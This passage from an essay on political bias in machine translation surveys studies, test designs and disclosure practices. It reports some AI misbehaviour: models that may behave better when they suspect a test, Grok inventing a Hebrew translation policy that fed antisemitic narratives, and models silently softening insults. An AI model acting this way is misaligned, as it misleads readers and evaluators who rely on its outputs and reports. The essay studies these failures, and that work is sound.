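χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The result is 0 in the first case and about 31 in the second. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in twenty.

*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared three translation models on five languages. It found shifts in sentiment, but none consistent enough in direction to count as a bias.

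Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, studied stance, the position a text takes on an issue. To detect systematic shifts of opinion between source texts and translations, they adapted McNemar's test and a test comparing two proportions. They confirmed that the tests responded to translations they had deliberately distorted by varying amounts, then tried twelve multilingual models. None reliably preserved stance in every language direction. That is a demanding standard, since a model fails it by shifting opinions in just one language direction. Still, a buyer can't assume from a BLEU or COMET score alone that a model's translations keep authors' opinions intact.

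Even a consistent shift may have nothing to do with politics. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) reports that the labels people give to culturally sensitive texts can change in translation, and that the cultural distance between the two languages matters a great deal. An angry complaint might come out milder in a more reserved language, no matter whom it was about. A test for political lean therefore has to compare the two political sides within the same pair of languages.

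### Speeches in the European Parliament

Lerner and Yvon (2025) made that comparison for 420 language pairs in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*. They aligned sentences across 21 languages from European Parliament debates held between 2009 and 2011, and recorded each speaker's political group. Five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in every direction. The researchers scored the results against the Parliament's own versions, using COMET and a sentence-level form of BLEU.

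Neither metric gives scores that are comparable across all language pairs, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair. The group with the worst translations got 0 points and the group with the best got 7. They then averaged the points over all 420 pairs, a method called a Borda count. If a model had no tendency to translate any group better or worse, every group would average about 3.5. These are the figures for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B:

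| Political group | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left (NGL) | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Centre-left (S&D) | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens and regionalists (EFA) | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptics (EFD) | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The centre-left, liberals and centre-right scored best, while the radical left and the members without a group scored badly under all five models, so scores didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right. The Greens were slightly above average by BLEU but second to last by COMET.

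A Borda count shows how consistent a gap is but not how large. A group that always came last by a tiny margin would get 0 points. In Llama 3.1 70B's raw BLEU scores, the centre-left led the radical left by 0.5 to 3.2 points out of 100, depending on the target language, and by 1.4 on average. Translations into English scored 41.6 for the centre-left and 39.8 for the radical left. The source language made a much larger difference, with English translations scoring 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

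The radical left might have talked about subjects that are harder to translate. To check, Lerner and Yvon used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topic. For Llama 3.1 70B, the speaker's group still had a separate effect in 288 of the 420 language pairs by BLEU and in 411 by COMET. The counts were nearly the same when they controlled for the speech's original language. But committees indicate topic only roughly and don't capture style, so a group whose members used more sarcasm or slogans could still score worse for that reason.

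The same researchers have since found a likelier explanation. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how predictable models find each party's texts. Their main measure, perplexity, is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. For a text t of L tokens:

perplexity(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

Lerner and Yvon also ranked five party families on election manifestos in ten languages, using a version of their measure that counts characters instead of tokens. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is fair, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8. In the European Parliament data, the groups whose texts were less predictable also tended to get worse translations. The models showed almost the same pattern before and after instruction tuning, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the gap to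 pretraining, when models learn from huge collections of text.

This explanation fits nationalists better than it fits the radical left. In the manifestos, socialist and other left parties scored between 1.5 and 2.2, which is close to fair, although that group also includes parties outside the radical left.

A gap in quality also doesn't necessarily mean a gap in softening. A speech loses points when its translation is clumsier than the reference, and just as easily when it is harsher. Lerner and Yvon call for smaller-scale human judgments before anybody acts on their results. Those judges would need to record what went wrong in each translation as well as how good it was. A model could soften unfamiliar language by replacing a rare insult with a common, milder word, but these scores can't show whether that happened.

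### Opinions that shift in rewriting

The clearest measurements of which way models lean politically come from experiments in which they edited English texts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave short texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The topics included abortion, gun control, nuclear energy, school uniforms, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One task was to improve social media posts, and the other was to turn an argument into a post. The instructions were to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

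Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the opinion in each original, x, and in each rewritten version, y, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five classifiers produced the scores by checking whether a text was closer in meaning to typical texts for or against the topic. The shift is:

β = y − x

In one original text, a feminist joked that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". In Llama 3.1 8B's version, she was "unapologetically beautiful" instead. The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, so β was about 0.26.

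Averaging β directly would treat 15 rewrites of one post as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers instead fitted a statistical model for each combination of language model and topic:

β = average shift + effect of the original stance + effect of the particular post + effect of the request's wording + remaining variation

The test used equal numbers of posts for and against each topic, so if a model made every post more moderate, the drop in supporters' scores and the rise in opponents' scores would roughly cancel. An average shift well away from zero means that the model moved posts towards one side.

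For Gemma 3 12B, the average differed reliably from zero on all six topics in the post-improvement task. It moved posts in favour of everything except atheism. The other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions where the shift was too small to be sure of. This main analysis left out rewrites that appeared to change sides, on the grounds that users wouldn't post them, but the researchers also counted these flips:

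| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
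| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

The last two rows come from the task of turning arguments into posts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment, changed sides much less often than Gemma on most of these topics. When it did change sides on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty, it mostly did so in the same direction as Gemma.

Some of this may come from a tendency to make every post more upbeat, which would make a model seem to support feminism, Clinton and Trump alike. But that tendency doesn't explain why arguments for the death penalty so often turned into posts against it. The results also don't match one party's programme, since many Americans who support gun control don't object to atheism.

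The classifiers also make mistakes. They labelled about 87% of the original posts correctly, and only 82% of those on feminism. On atheism, they seem to have partly measured how religious a post sounded, since one of the examples of growing opposition to atheism is a post by someone nervous about becoming a vicar. In other flips, the models simply misread the post. For example, Ministral turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged as a joke about a climate hoax, into a sincere call for climate action.

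Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic. The opinions in those statements correlated with the average shifts at r = .41, so they account for about a sixth of the variation in how the models changed other people's posts (r² ≈ .17). On atheism, the models wrote favorably but moved posts against it. A political questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for testing the task itself.

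Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, added a comparison with human editing. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each essay and the student's own revision. Three models then revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in one direction, even when asked only to correct grammar or make minimal edits. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" from a student's conclusion that America was not ready for self-driving cars, and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

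Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction of the models' changes with sentence embeddings, which are sensitive to style as well as opinion. The models' versions had fewer pronouns and more adjectives, so a common direction could partly reflect a common style. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model. But the heavy users chose how much to rely on it, and people without a strong opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them.

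Both teams tested rewriting within English. A translator has less freedom than an editor asked to make a post "more engaging", so shifts in translation may well be smaller. But most readers of a translation can't compare it with the original, as someone who asks for an edit can.

### Attacks that differ only in their target

A direct test of translation would use pairs of texts that are identical except for whom they attack. The sentence about the hospital could become:

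- *I ladri del Partito A hanno svuotato le casse dell'ospedale e poi hanno dato la colpa alle infermiere.*
- *I ladri del Partito B hanno svuotato le casse dell'ospedale e poi hanno dato la colpa alle infermiere.*

In English, both sentences are accusations that the party's thieves emptied the hospital's coffers and then blamed the nurses. A real test would name real parties, since a model has had no chance to learn a preference between invented ones. Invented parties are still useful as a control, because if the model appears to favor one over another, something is probably wrong with the test.

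Testers should choose sentences that models are likely to soften. Good candidates contain an insult with an obvious equivalent in the target language, so that a softer translation can't be explained by the lack of a matching word. The accusation should also be about equally believable for both parties, which rules out "Stalinists" but allows "thieves", "cowards" and "liars" in most cases.

Testers have to treat the parties equally when they search for sentences whose meaning the model is likely to change. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on Party A, keeps the 200 that the model softened, and then swaps in Party B. The model softened some of those 200 by chance and wouldn't do so again, so it will seem to treat Party B more harshly even if it has no lean. It is safer to choose the sentences using invented parties, then swap in the real parties and collect new translations.

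The model should translate each text in a separate conversation, in response to an ordinary request. The tester then replaces the party's name with "Party X" in both the source and the translation, and bilingual judges decide whether the translation is softer than the source, equally strong or harsher. They should record harsher translations because a model can also favour one party by making attacks on its rival harsher. The tester should also count refusals separately for each party. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed refusals from their analysis. This made little difference for most models, but gpt-oss-20b refused nearly 9% of requests to improve a post.

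Suppose a tester has 200 such pairs and gets these results:

| | Attacks on Party A | Attacks on Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 200 | 200 |
| Softened | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Softened, with an accurate note | 12 | 10 |
| Softened without a note | 48 (24%) | 10 (5%) |

The gap in softening is 20 percentage points. A standard formula gives a 95% interval for it:

0.30 − 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.08

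The interval runs from about 12 to 28 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The formula treats the two sets as unrelated, but the texts come in matched pairs, and the tester can use that. Suppose the model softened both versions in 15 pairs, which leaves 45 pairs where it softened only the attack on Party A and 5 where it softened only the attack on Party B. McNemar's test gives (45 − 5)² / (45 + 5) = 32, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. An interval based on the pairs is slightly narrower, at about 14 to 26 points.

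The notes make the imbalance worse, because the model disclosed half of its softening of attacks on Party B but only a fifth of its softening of attacks on Party A. It softened attacks on Party A three times as often as attacks on Party B overall, and almost five times as often without disclosing it. Readers who rely on the notes would still get too mild an idea of what people write about Party A.

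Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a gap this large, but not a small one. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the first formula would give an interval from about −2 to 12 points, which is consistent with no lean. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points would take roughly 1,300 texts for each party.

### Whether the model could have done better

The tester next has to find out whether the model softened the 60 attacks because it lacked the skill to translate them accurately. One way is to repeat those requests with an added instruction to keep every insult at full force. If 54 of the new translations are accurate, lack of skill is a poor explanation for most of the softening. The model may have lacked the skill to translate the other six, or it may have resisted the instruction.

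Some of the 54 might have come out right on a second attempt even without the instruction, and repeating the original request as well would show how many. A correct second attempt shows that the model can translate the sentence, whether the result came from the instruction or from chance. Judges should reject any translation that goes further than the source, since Nishimwe and colleagues found that instructions to preserve profanity sometimes made Gemma add swear words.

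In the 45 pairs where the model softened only the attack on Party A, it translated the same insult at full strength when Party B was the target, so not knowing the word can't explain the softening.

The tester should also retest the 20 softened attacks on Party B with the instruction. If it fixes 18 of them, the model can translate attacks on both parties about equally well, and the difference is in what it does by default. If it fixes only 5, the model softened attacks on Party B mostly because it lacked the skill to translate them faithfully, and the gap in avoidable softening is even wider than the gap in the first count.

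### Imperfect pairs, partisan judges and suspicious models

No two political texts match perfectly. Calling a party "thieves" means something different when a court has just convicted its treasurer, and the model's training data may include the conviction. One party's name may also appear more often in that data, or beside different words. These differences are a problem only if they mostly push in the same direction, so testers should use many kinds of accusation, several parties on each side, and more than one country. A gap that appears only with the word "thieves" would be much less interesting than one that also appears with "cowards" and "liars". Testers should also repeat the analysis without any pairs that readers find less believable for one party.

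Testers need to report results from different languages separately. ChatGPT-4 leaned one way when translating from Hebrew into English and the other way from English into Hebrew, and an average of the two might have shown no lean. But a tester who checks ten models in twenty language pairs will find some differences by chance, so it helps to name the main comparison in advance.

Judges' own politics can bias their assessments. A supporter of Party A may think "officials" is a fair translation of "thieves". Hiding the party's name removes most of this bias, though a judge may still recognise the party from the details of a scandal. Testers can also recruit judges who support each party and publish each group's results separately. If both groups find a similar gap, the judges' partisanship is unlikely to be the cause.

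AI judges are cheaper but harder to balance, because their answers can change with the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in several languages. Between the Spanish and French versions, Qwen 2.5's score on the economic scale shifted by −0.312 with the official translations and by +1.062 with machine translations. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, measures how often a model labels a text normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. A judge that did this would score an accurate English translation as harsher than its Urdu source. Showing the judge both texts together and asking whether one is weaker is better than scoring each separately and subtracting.

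A model might also recognise that it is being tested, since translators are rarely given two hundred symmetrical insults. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using a separate conversation for each attack and placing it in the middle of an ordinary article. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate its lean, so a large gap would still be meaningful but a small one wouldn't be very reassuring. Testers can compare the results with translations of real columns and speeches, which are less well matched but harder to recognise as a test.

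### Tracing a lean to its cause

A lean doesn't show that anyone intended it, since training data, raters' preferences or an app's instructions could each produce the same 45 lopsided pairs. Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most. Lerner and Yvon trace the uneven quality of political translations to the first stage, while Bladon and Bent, cited in Gorovaia and colleagues' recipe study, found that geopolitical bias comes largely from post-training. These findings can both be right, because one team measured translation quality and the other measured geopolitical bias.

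Tsirtsis and colleagues showed how a tester can find a cause of political lean outside the model. The social network X has a feature that uses Grok to explain posts, and has published the instructions it gives Grok. The researchers recreated the feature and tried it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations supported the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one that encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

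The same method would work for a translation app. A tester with access to the app's instructions can remove them one by one and rerun the 200 pairs each time. If the gap disappears, the developer can fix it by changing a sentence in the instructions. If it remains, the cause is probably in the model. A developer with access to earlier versions of the model can then check whether the gap appeared before or after post-training.

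## What a translator should disclose and how

Developers need time to trace a lean to its cause, and some losses have no remedy because the target language can't express what the source does. In both cases readers depend on disclosure, which is any signal that tells them what the translator changed, withheld or guessed. A disclosure is adequate if it meets four conditions:

1. The reader sees it without having to look for it.
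2. It identifies the passage.
3. It specifies what the translator changed, withheld or guessed.
4. It gives the true reason.

A general warning that translations may contain errors meets only the first condition. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, notes that AI companies have issued disclaimers, while officials and doctors use translation tools for asylum claims and medical instructions. Alibaba's error notice told users little more than that something had failed.

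The reason for an omission affects what the reader should do next. If a sentence is missing because the scan was blurred, the reader needs a better scan, but if the app blocks the content, they need a different translator.

### Forms of disclosure

Suppose a Russian woman writes in a letter, *Moya nevestka, eta dryan, ukrala koltso*. *Nevestka* can mean a son's wife or a brother's wife, and English has no everyday word that covers only those two. *Dryan* is an insult, roughly "piece of trash".

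| Form | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Bracketed insertion | My daughter-in-law [or sister-in-law], that piece of trash, stole the ring. |
| Translator's note | My daughter-in-law, that piece of trash, stole the ring. *Note: the Russian word can also mean a brother's wife.* |
| Alternative renderings | Two complete sentences, one with "daughter-in-law" and one with "sister-in-law" |
| Clarifying question | Is this the wife of the writer's son or of her brother? |
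| Partial refusal | My daughter-in-law [or sister-in-law], [insult omitted: this app blocks abusive language], stole the ring. |
| Change log | A clean translation, with a separate entry: "Line 1, *nevestka*: 'daughter-in-law' is a guess; could be 'sister-in-law'." |

Words in brackets stay with the sentence when someone copies it into an email, whereas a note underneath easily gets lost. But brackets suit a few words at most, and a reader may think the author wrote them. Notes have room for an explanation. Giving alternative translations works well for one short sentence but badly for a letter with several ambiguities.

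A clarifying question is best when the user knows the answer. A relative of the letter writer could say at once what *nevestka* meant in the letter, but a police officer with a stack of seized letters couldn't. In the recipe experiment, GPT-5 and Claude often asked which language people meant, and every user could have answered. A translator that refuses to translate part of a text should show where it left something out and give the true reason.

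Human translators use most of these forms. Translators of certificates write "[illegible]" or "[signature]", and French publishers label footnotes "N.d.T." (*note du traducteur*) to separate them from the author's. Court interpreters who need to clarify something refer to themselves as "the interpreter", so that nobody attributes the question to the witness. When a translator reports a problem to the client, as AUSIT expects, the client can decide what the final readers should see. These conventions all make clear who is speaking, which an unmarked comment inside a translation does not.

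### "Hebrew is not currently supported"

A notice can be accurate and still mislead people who don't know which company issued it. In November 2025, people trying to read some Hebrew posts on X got the message "Hebrew is not currently supported for translation", though others translated normally. Grok said X had decided not to translate posts that AI had classified as inflammatory, according to al-bab's early account, *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew*. When asked for a post that sounded worse in translation, Grok gave a sports fan's "We slaughtered them in the game", which is just as harmless in English.

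Grok also gave a broader version, that X had disabled all automatic translation for Hebrew as "an official X policy". Israel Hayom printed that answer in *The strange case of X and Hebrew policy* (2025) but doubted it, because the "see translation" option still appeared on Hebrew posts and X had not commented. Two days later, Elhusseiny's *Grok Suspends Hebrew Translations on X* (2025) presented the suspension as a fact "confirmed by AI Grok".

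The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it's not* found that Grok had invented the policy. The post that seems to have started the rumour advertised a pop group's single and contained no hate speech. The message was a pop-up from the iPhone's built-in translation tool, not from X. The Forward suspects that the mixture of Hebrew and English letters caused the tool's error.

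The pop-up probably appeared simply because Apple's tool couldn't translate Hebrew. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* doesn't include Hebrew among the languages for system-wide translation, and Mendes's *iOS 27 adds nine new languages and accents to Apple Translate* lists it as new in the 2026 version. The mixed letters may still explain why X's own translation failed on that post, leaving the user with Apple's.

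If so, the notice met all four conditions. It was visible, appeared on the post it concerned, and accurately described what Apple's software couldn't do. People drew a false conclusion because they thought the notice came from X. A notice should therefore name the system that issued it when a phone, an app and a social network can each translate the same post.

Grok's explanation failed the fourth condition and did more harm than the pop-up. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Misinformation on X Quickly Morphs Into Antisemitic Narratives* reports that many users treated the explanation as evidence. The group, which campaigns against antisemitism, tracked more than 200,000 posts on the subject and saw a surge of antisemitic responses. X doesn't seem to have confirmed any such policy since.

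According to the Forward, Grok was probably repeating speculation from users who were discussing the screenshot. Such answers call for caution. Elhusseiny's article reports that when Grok had explained its own brief suspension from X that August, Elon Musk replied that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." A model asked about a missing translation often lacks this kind of information too, because a separate filter or another company's software may have removed the text. The program that blocks or alters a passage should generate the notice, since it has the record of what happened. A model without that record should disclose that it can't identify the reason.

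### Two genders in Google Translate

Since December 2018, Google Translate has disclosed ambiguities like the one in the Turkish *o bir doktor*. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the first version handled a Turkish sentence:

1. A classifier judged whether the sentence left a person's gender open. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries did.
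2. If so, the system requested a feminine, a masculine and a default translation, using a marker at the start of the sentence to specify the gender.
3. A final check compared the feminine and masculine versions. If they differed in anything but gender, even "really" against "actually", the user saw only the default.

Because of this strict check, only about 60% of eligible sentences got both versions, and the rest got a single gendered translation. A user who had learned to expect a pair could wrongly take a lone "he" to mean that the Turkish specified a man.

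In April 2020 Google changed the method. The system now made one translation and, if it had added a gender, rewrote that sentence with the other gender, so the two versions were much more likely to match apart from gender. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that for Turkish the new method reduced unsupported choices of gender by 95%, up from 60% with the old one. Google also extended the new method to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, with reductions of at least 90%, and added English-to-Spanish translation using the old method. When the system showed a pair, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

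The feature still existed in mid-2026, but with limits. According to Google's help page, the message "Translations are gender-specific" appears above the two versions. They are listed alphabetically by gender label, so "feminine" comes first in English, and the order doesn't indicate which is more likely. Several languages have paired translations for single words, but fewer have them for short phrases and sentences. A second message, "Gender-specific translations are limited", means the system may be showing only one of several possible translations. This is useful in some cases where a lone "he" would otherwise look certain.

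Pairs become impractical in longer texts. If a text mentions five people and leaves each one's gender open, it has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way for an ordinary translation model to produce all the grammatically correct alternatives without slowing down, so that an interface could let users resolve each ambiguity. Fairslator, a translation tool, asks the user questions instead. Its developer considers this a better experience than Google's pairs, but calls that a subjective judgement and has not made a comprehensive comparison.

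Google has since added explanations that users have to request. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026), published in February, announced alternative phrasings in the Translate app, with an "understand" button for an overview and an "ask" button for questions. Google was still promoting both buttons that spring, on the service's 20th anniversary. They should help someone choose how to word a message, but they don't work as a warning, because a reader who doesn't suspect that an insult was softened has no reason to tap "understand".

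### Whether readers notice and use warnings

Readers who don't know the source language seldom find translation errors on their own, so they need to be told about them. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors read four Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and chose which of two pictures each message described. One message meant "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but its translation began "Write letters and signs", which fit the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct picture of a decorated floor.

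Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish noticed neither, even though English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in an earlier check. Many people relied on faulty translations because they had no way to evaluate them, not because they assumed they were correct. The task was a low-stakes game. People may read a legal letter more suspiciously, but they couldn't identify the wrong word through suspicion alone.

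Warnings help if people can interpret them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translations, half of them unsafe, first without help and then with one of four aids:

| Aid | What participants saw | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|
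| Error highlights | Suspect words marked in the Spanish | No significant improvement |
| Model-written explanation | A short assessment by Llama 3 70B | Yes |
| Back-translation | The Spanish turned back into English | Yes |
| Question table | Answers from the English original beside answers from the back-translation | Yes, the most |

The highlights may have failed because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. Someone reading a translation into their own language might find them more useful. The explanations, which are the closest of the four aids to a translator's note, improved decisions overall. But both the explanations and the highlights led people to abandon correct decisions more often than the other two aids did. The question tables did best, perhaps because people could see a mismatch and judge for themselves whether it mattered.

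A good note should therefore give the reader the evidence, as in "The Russian word is an insult, roughly 'piece of trash'", rather than a verdict such as "The tone may be inaccurate". But Ki and colleagues tested quality checks on deliberately inserted errors, not a translator's disclosure of its own choices. Their participants could also read the original but not the translation, whereas most readers of a translation can't read the original.

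### What disclosure costs

Llama's explanations averaged 46 words. At that rate, notes on every sentence of a 20-sentence letter would add more than 900 words. Most would concern routine choices, and a reader who starts skipping them may well miss an important one, such as a note that the translator guessed who owed money.

Notes inside a translation can break subtitles, and a program that analyses thousands of translated reviews would treat "I have softened this insult" as the customer's words. A change log in a separate file avoids both problems. It can list the line, the source words, the words chosen and the reason for each change. OpenAI's rule that a model should return only the translation when a developer asks for that would be less of an obstacle if the developer also asked for the log.

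However, a log that only engineers open doesn't inform the audience. A streaming service could show "Some insults softened" on the film's information page and link to the log. A news archive could put a symbol beside each translated sentence that has an entry in the log. Neither would interrupt the text, and readers could still look up the exact words.

A disclosure should describe only how the translation relates to the original, but some notes lecture the reader. "This letter contains demeaning language that can damage families" is a judgment on the woman who wrote about the ring and adds no information about what she wrote. A translator may have good reason to add a warning if, for example, a leaflet gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. The warning belongs outside the translation, which should keep the dose as written.

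### A threshold for flagging

A translator should flag a change, loss or guess if knowing about it would change a reasonable reader's view of what the author said. The translator should first translate the text as faithfully as the task allows, because a note doesn't excuse an unnecessary change. Some licensed changes also need flagging, because a loss that the target language forces can still leave the reader with a false belief.

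A model that tends to soften insults may also rate the softening as too minor to mention. Developers can reduce that risk by requiring the model to flag certain changes, however minor it rates them, such as a missing sentence, a weakened accusation, or a named country where the source has only "the enemy". A court may need to know about a lost nuance that a tourist would ignore, so a model given the translation's purpose should adjust its threshold for flagging changes accordingly.

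A colleague writes about a late report using the Swedish idiom *Det är ingen ko på isen* ("There is no cow on the ice"), and the model translates it as "There's no rush." The translation loses the image but keeps the colleague's meaning, so the model doesn't need to flag the change unless the reader is studying Swedish.

Suppose a business partner writes, *Kita harus membayar denda itu*, and a model translates it as "We have to pay the fine." Indonesian has two words for "we". *Kita* normally includes the person addressed, while *kami* excludes them. The English is accurate but doesn't show which word the partner used. A reader who assumes that the partner's firm will pay alone would badly misunderstand the message, so the model should add, "The Indonesian 'we' normally includes you."

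Suppose a model is translating for an app whose developer has told it not to produce profanity, and an employee complains in Portuguese, *O diretor é um vigarista de merda*, roughly "The director is a fucking crook." Translating this as "The director is a crook" would keep the accusation but lose much of the anger, which could matter to a manager deciding how urgently to respond. The model should instead write "The director is a [profanity omitted: app rules] crook." Replacing "crook" with "difficult man" would be unjustified even with a note, because "crook" isn't profanity.

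## Training models to disclose their changes

Developers can instruct a model to flag changes above a certain threshold, but instructions may not overcome a habit that training has rewarded. Ge and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini examples of suitably harsh translations, and annotators still complained that it softened insults. To change a model's default behavior, developers have to change its training, which is easier if they know what causes its silent changes.

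### Where silent changes may come from

Training data is the simplest explanation for why models change meaning when they translate. Subtitlers use euphemisms, publishers cut paragraphs, and newspapers in different languages prefer different names for the same place. A model that imitates them will soften, omit and reframe even if nobody wanted it to.

Preference training could have the same effect if the politeness it rewards in conversation carries over to translating other people's insults. Rewards based on quality metrics are a third possible cause, because training does little to discourage softened verbs if the metric barely penalizes them.

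Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested whether national bias appears before or after post-training. They used base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models, each from a different developer. The base versions had only been through pretraining. The models read short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, with 28 pairs of countries swapped in. In separate questions, the models chose which side had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably.

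Bladon and Bent measured how much models favoured China, in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 and the chat version +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Instructing the chat version to be as neutral as possible roughly halved its preference. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards its developer's side. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven families, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

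The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that Qwen shields China when it translates. Bladon and Bent couldn't identify which step of post-training caused the shift or whether anyone intended it. They also say the base models may have had preferences that the questions didn't reveal. An earlier study, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), found the opposite pattern in a different model family. On its measure of geopolitical bias, the base model BLOOM scored 94.2 and the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ scored 37.1. Post-training can apparently add or reduce bias, probably depending on what the developer rewards.

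Some unfaithful output has nothing to do with preferences. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, found internal features in Google's small Gemma 2 model that help it detect when to start translating. Amplifying one of them reduced the share of unfaithful English-to-Chinese outputs from 19.15% to 10.42%. These outputs included refusals, empty replies and replies in the wrong language. Rewarding candour would do little to fix failures that occur because a model hasn't detected that it should translate.

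### Training on better and worse translations

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, and makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, used it to reduce omissions and invented content. They had found that two quality metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET, were reliable for very good and very bad translations but often gave high scores to fluent ones that had lost or invented part of the message. Their method works like this:

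1. For each of about 20,000 source texts, GPT-4o-mini writes four translations and the model they want to improve writes four more.
2. CometKiwi gives each translation a quality score from 0 to 100.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges how fully each translation matches the source. A full match keeps its whole score, a partial match keeps 70% or 30% of it, and a translation that doesn't match keeps 10%.
4. A program combines the result with the probability that the model itself assigns to the translation, and ranks all eight.
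5. The program pairs the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
6. Training adjusts the model to prefer the better translation in each pair.

Suppose a fluent translation of a letter drops a clause and scores 90 on CometKiwi, while a clumsier but complete one scores 80. If GPT-4o-mini rates the fluent one as a 70% match, its score falls to 63 and the complete translation ranks higher.

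For each pair, training reduces this quantity, where x is the source text and π is the probability the model assigns to a translation:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(better | x) / π(worse | x)]) − log π(better | x)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first term shrinks as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The second term keeps the better translation probable, so that the model can't reduce the first term just by making the worse one very improbable.

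Under more standard training, about 6% of the model's translations contained partial errors, and M2PO reduced this to 3.0%. Human experts also judged 450 translations, rating 72.67% of the original model's as full matches, 89.11% of the M2PO model's, and 87.11% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how the models perform on everyday text.

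Wang and colleagues targeted missing and invented content, and their method might not reduce softening. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of the candidates and judged all of them. If it rates "self-serving figures" as a full match for *parásitos*, the training will teach the other model to treat the two as equivalent. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with open models also improved faithfulness, but by less, and an open model may be just as biased toward mild wording.

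Using the model's own probabilities is also risky. Wang and colleagues included them because models tend to assign lower probability to translations that omit or invent content. But a model that tends to soften text presumably assigns higher probability to the softer wording. The weight on its own judgment rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, which could strengthen that tendency.

### How models game a quality metric

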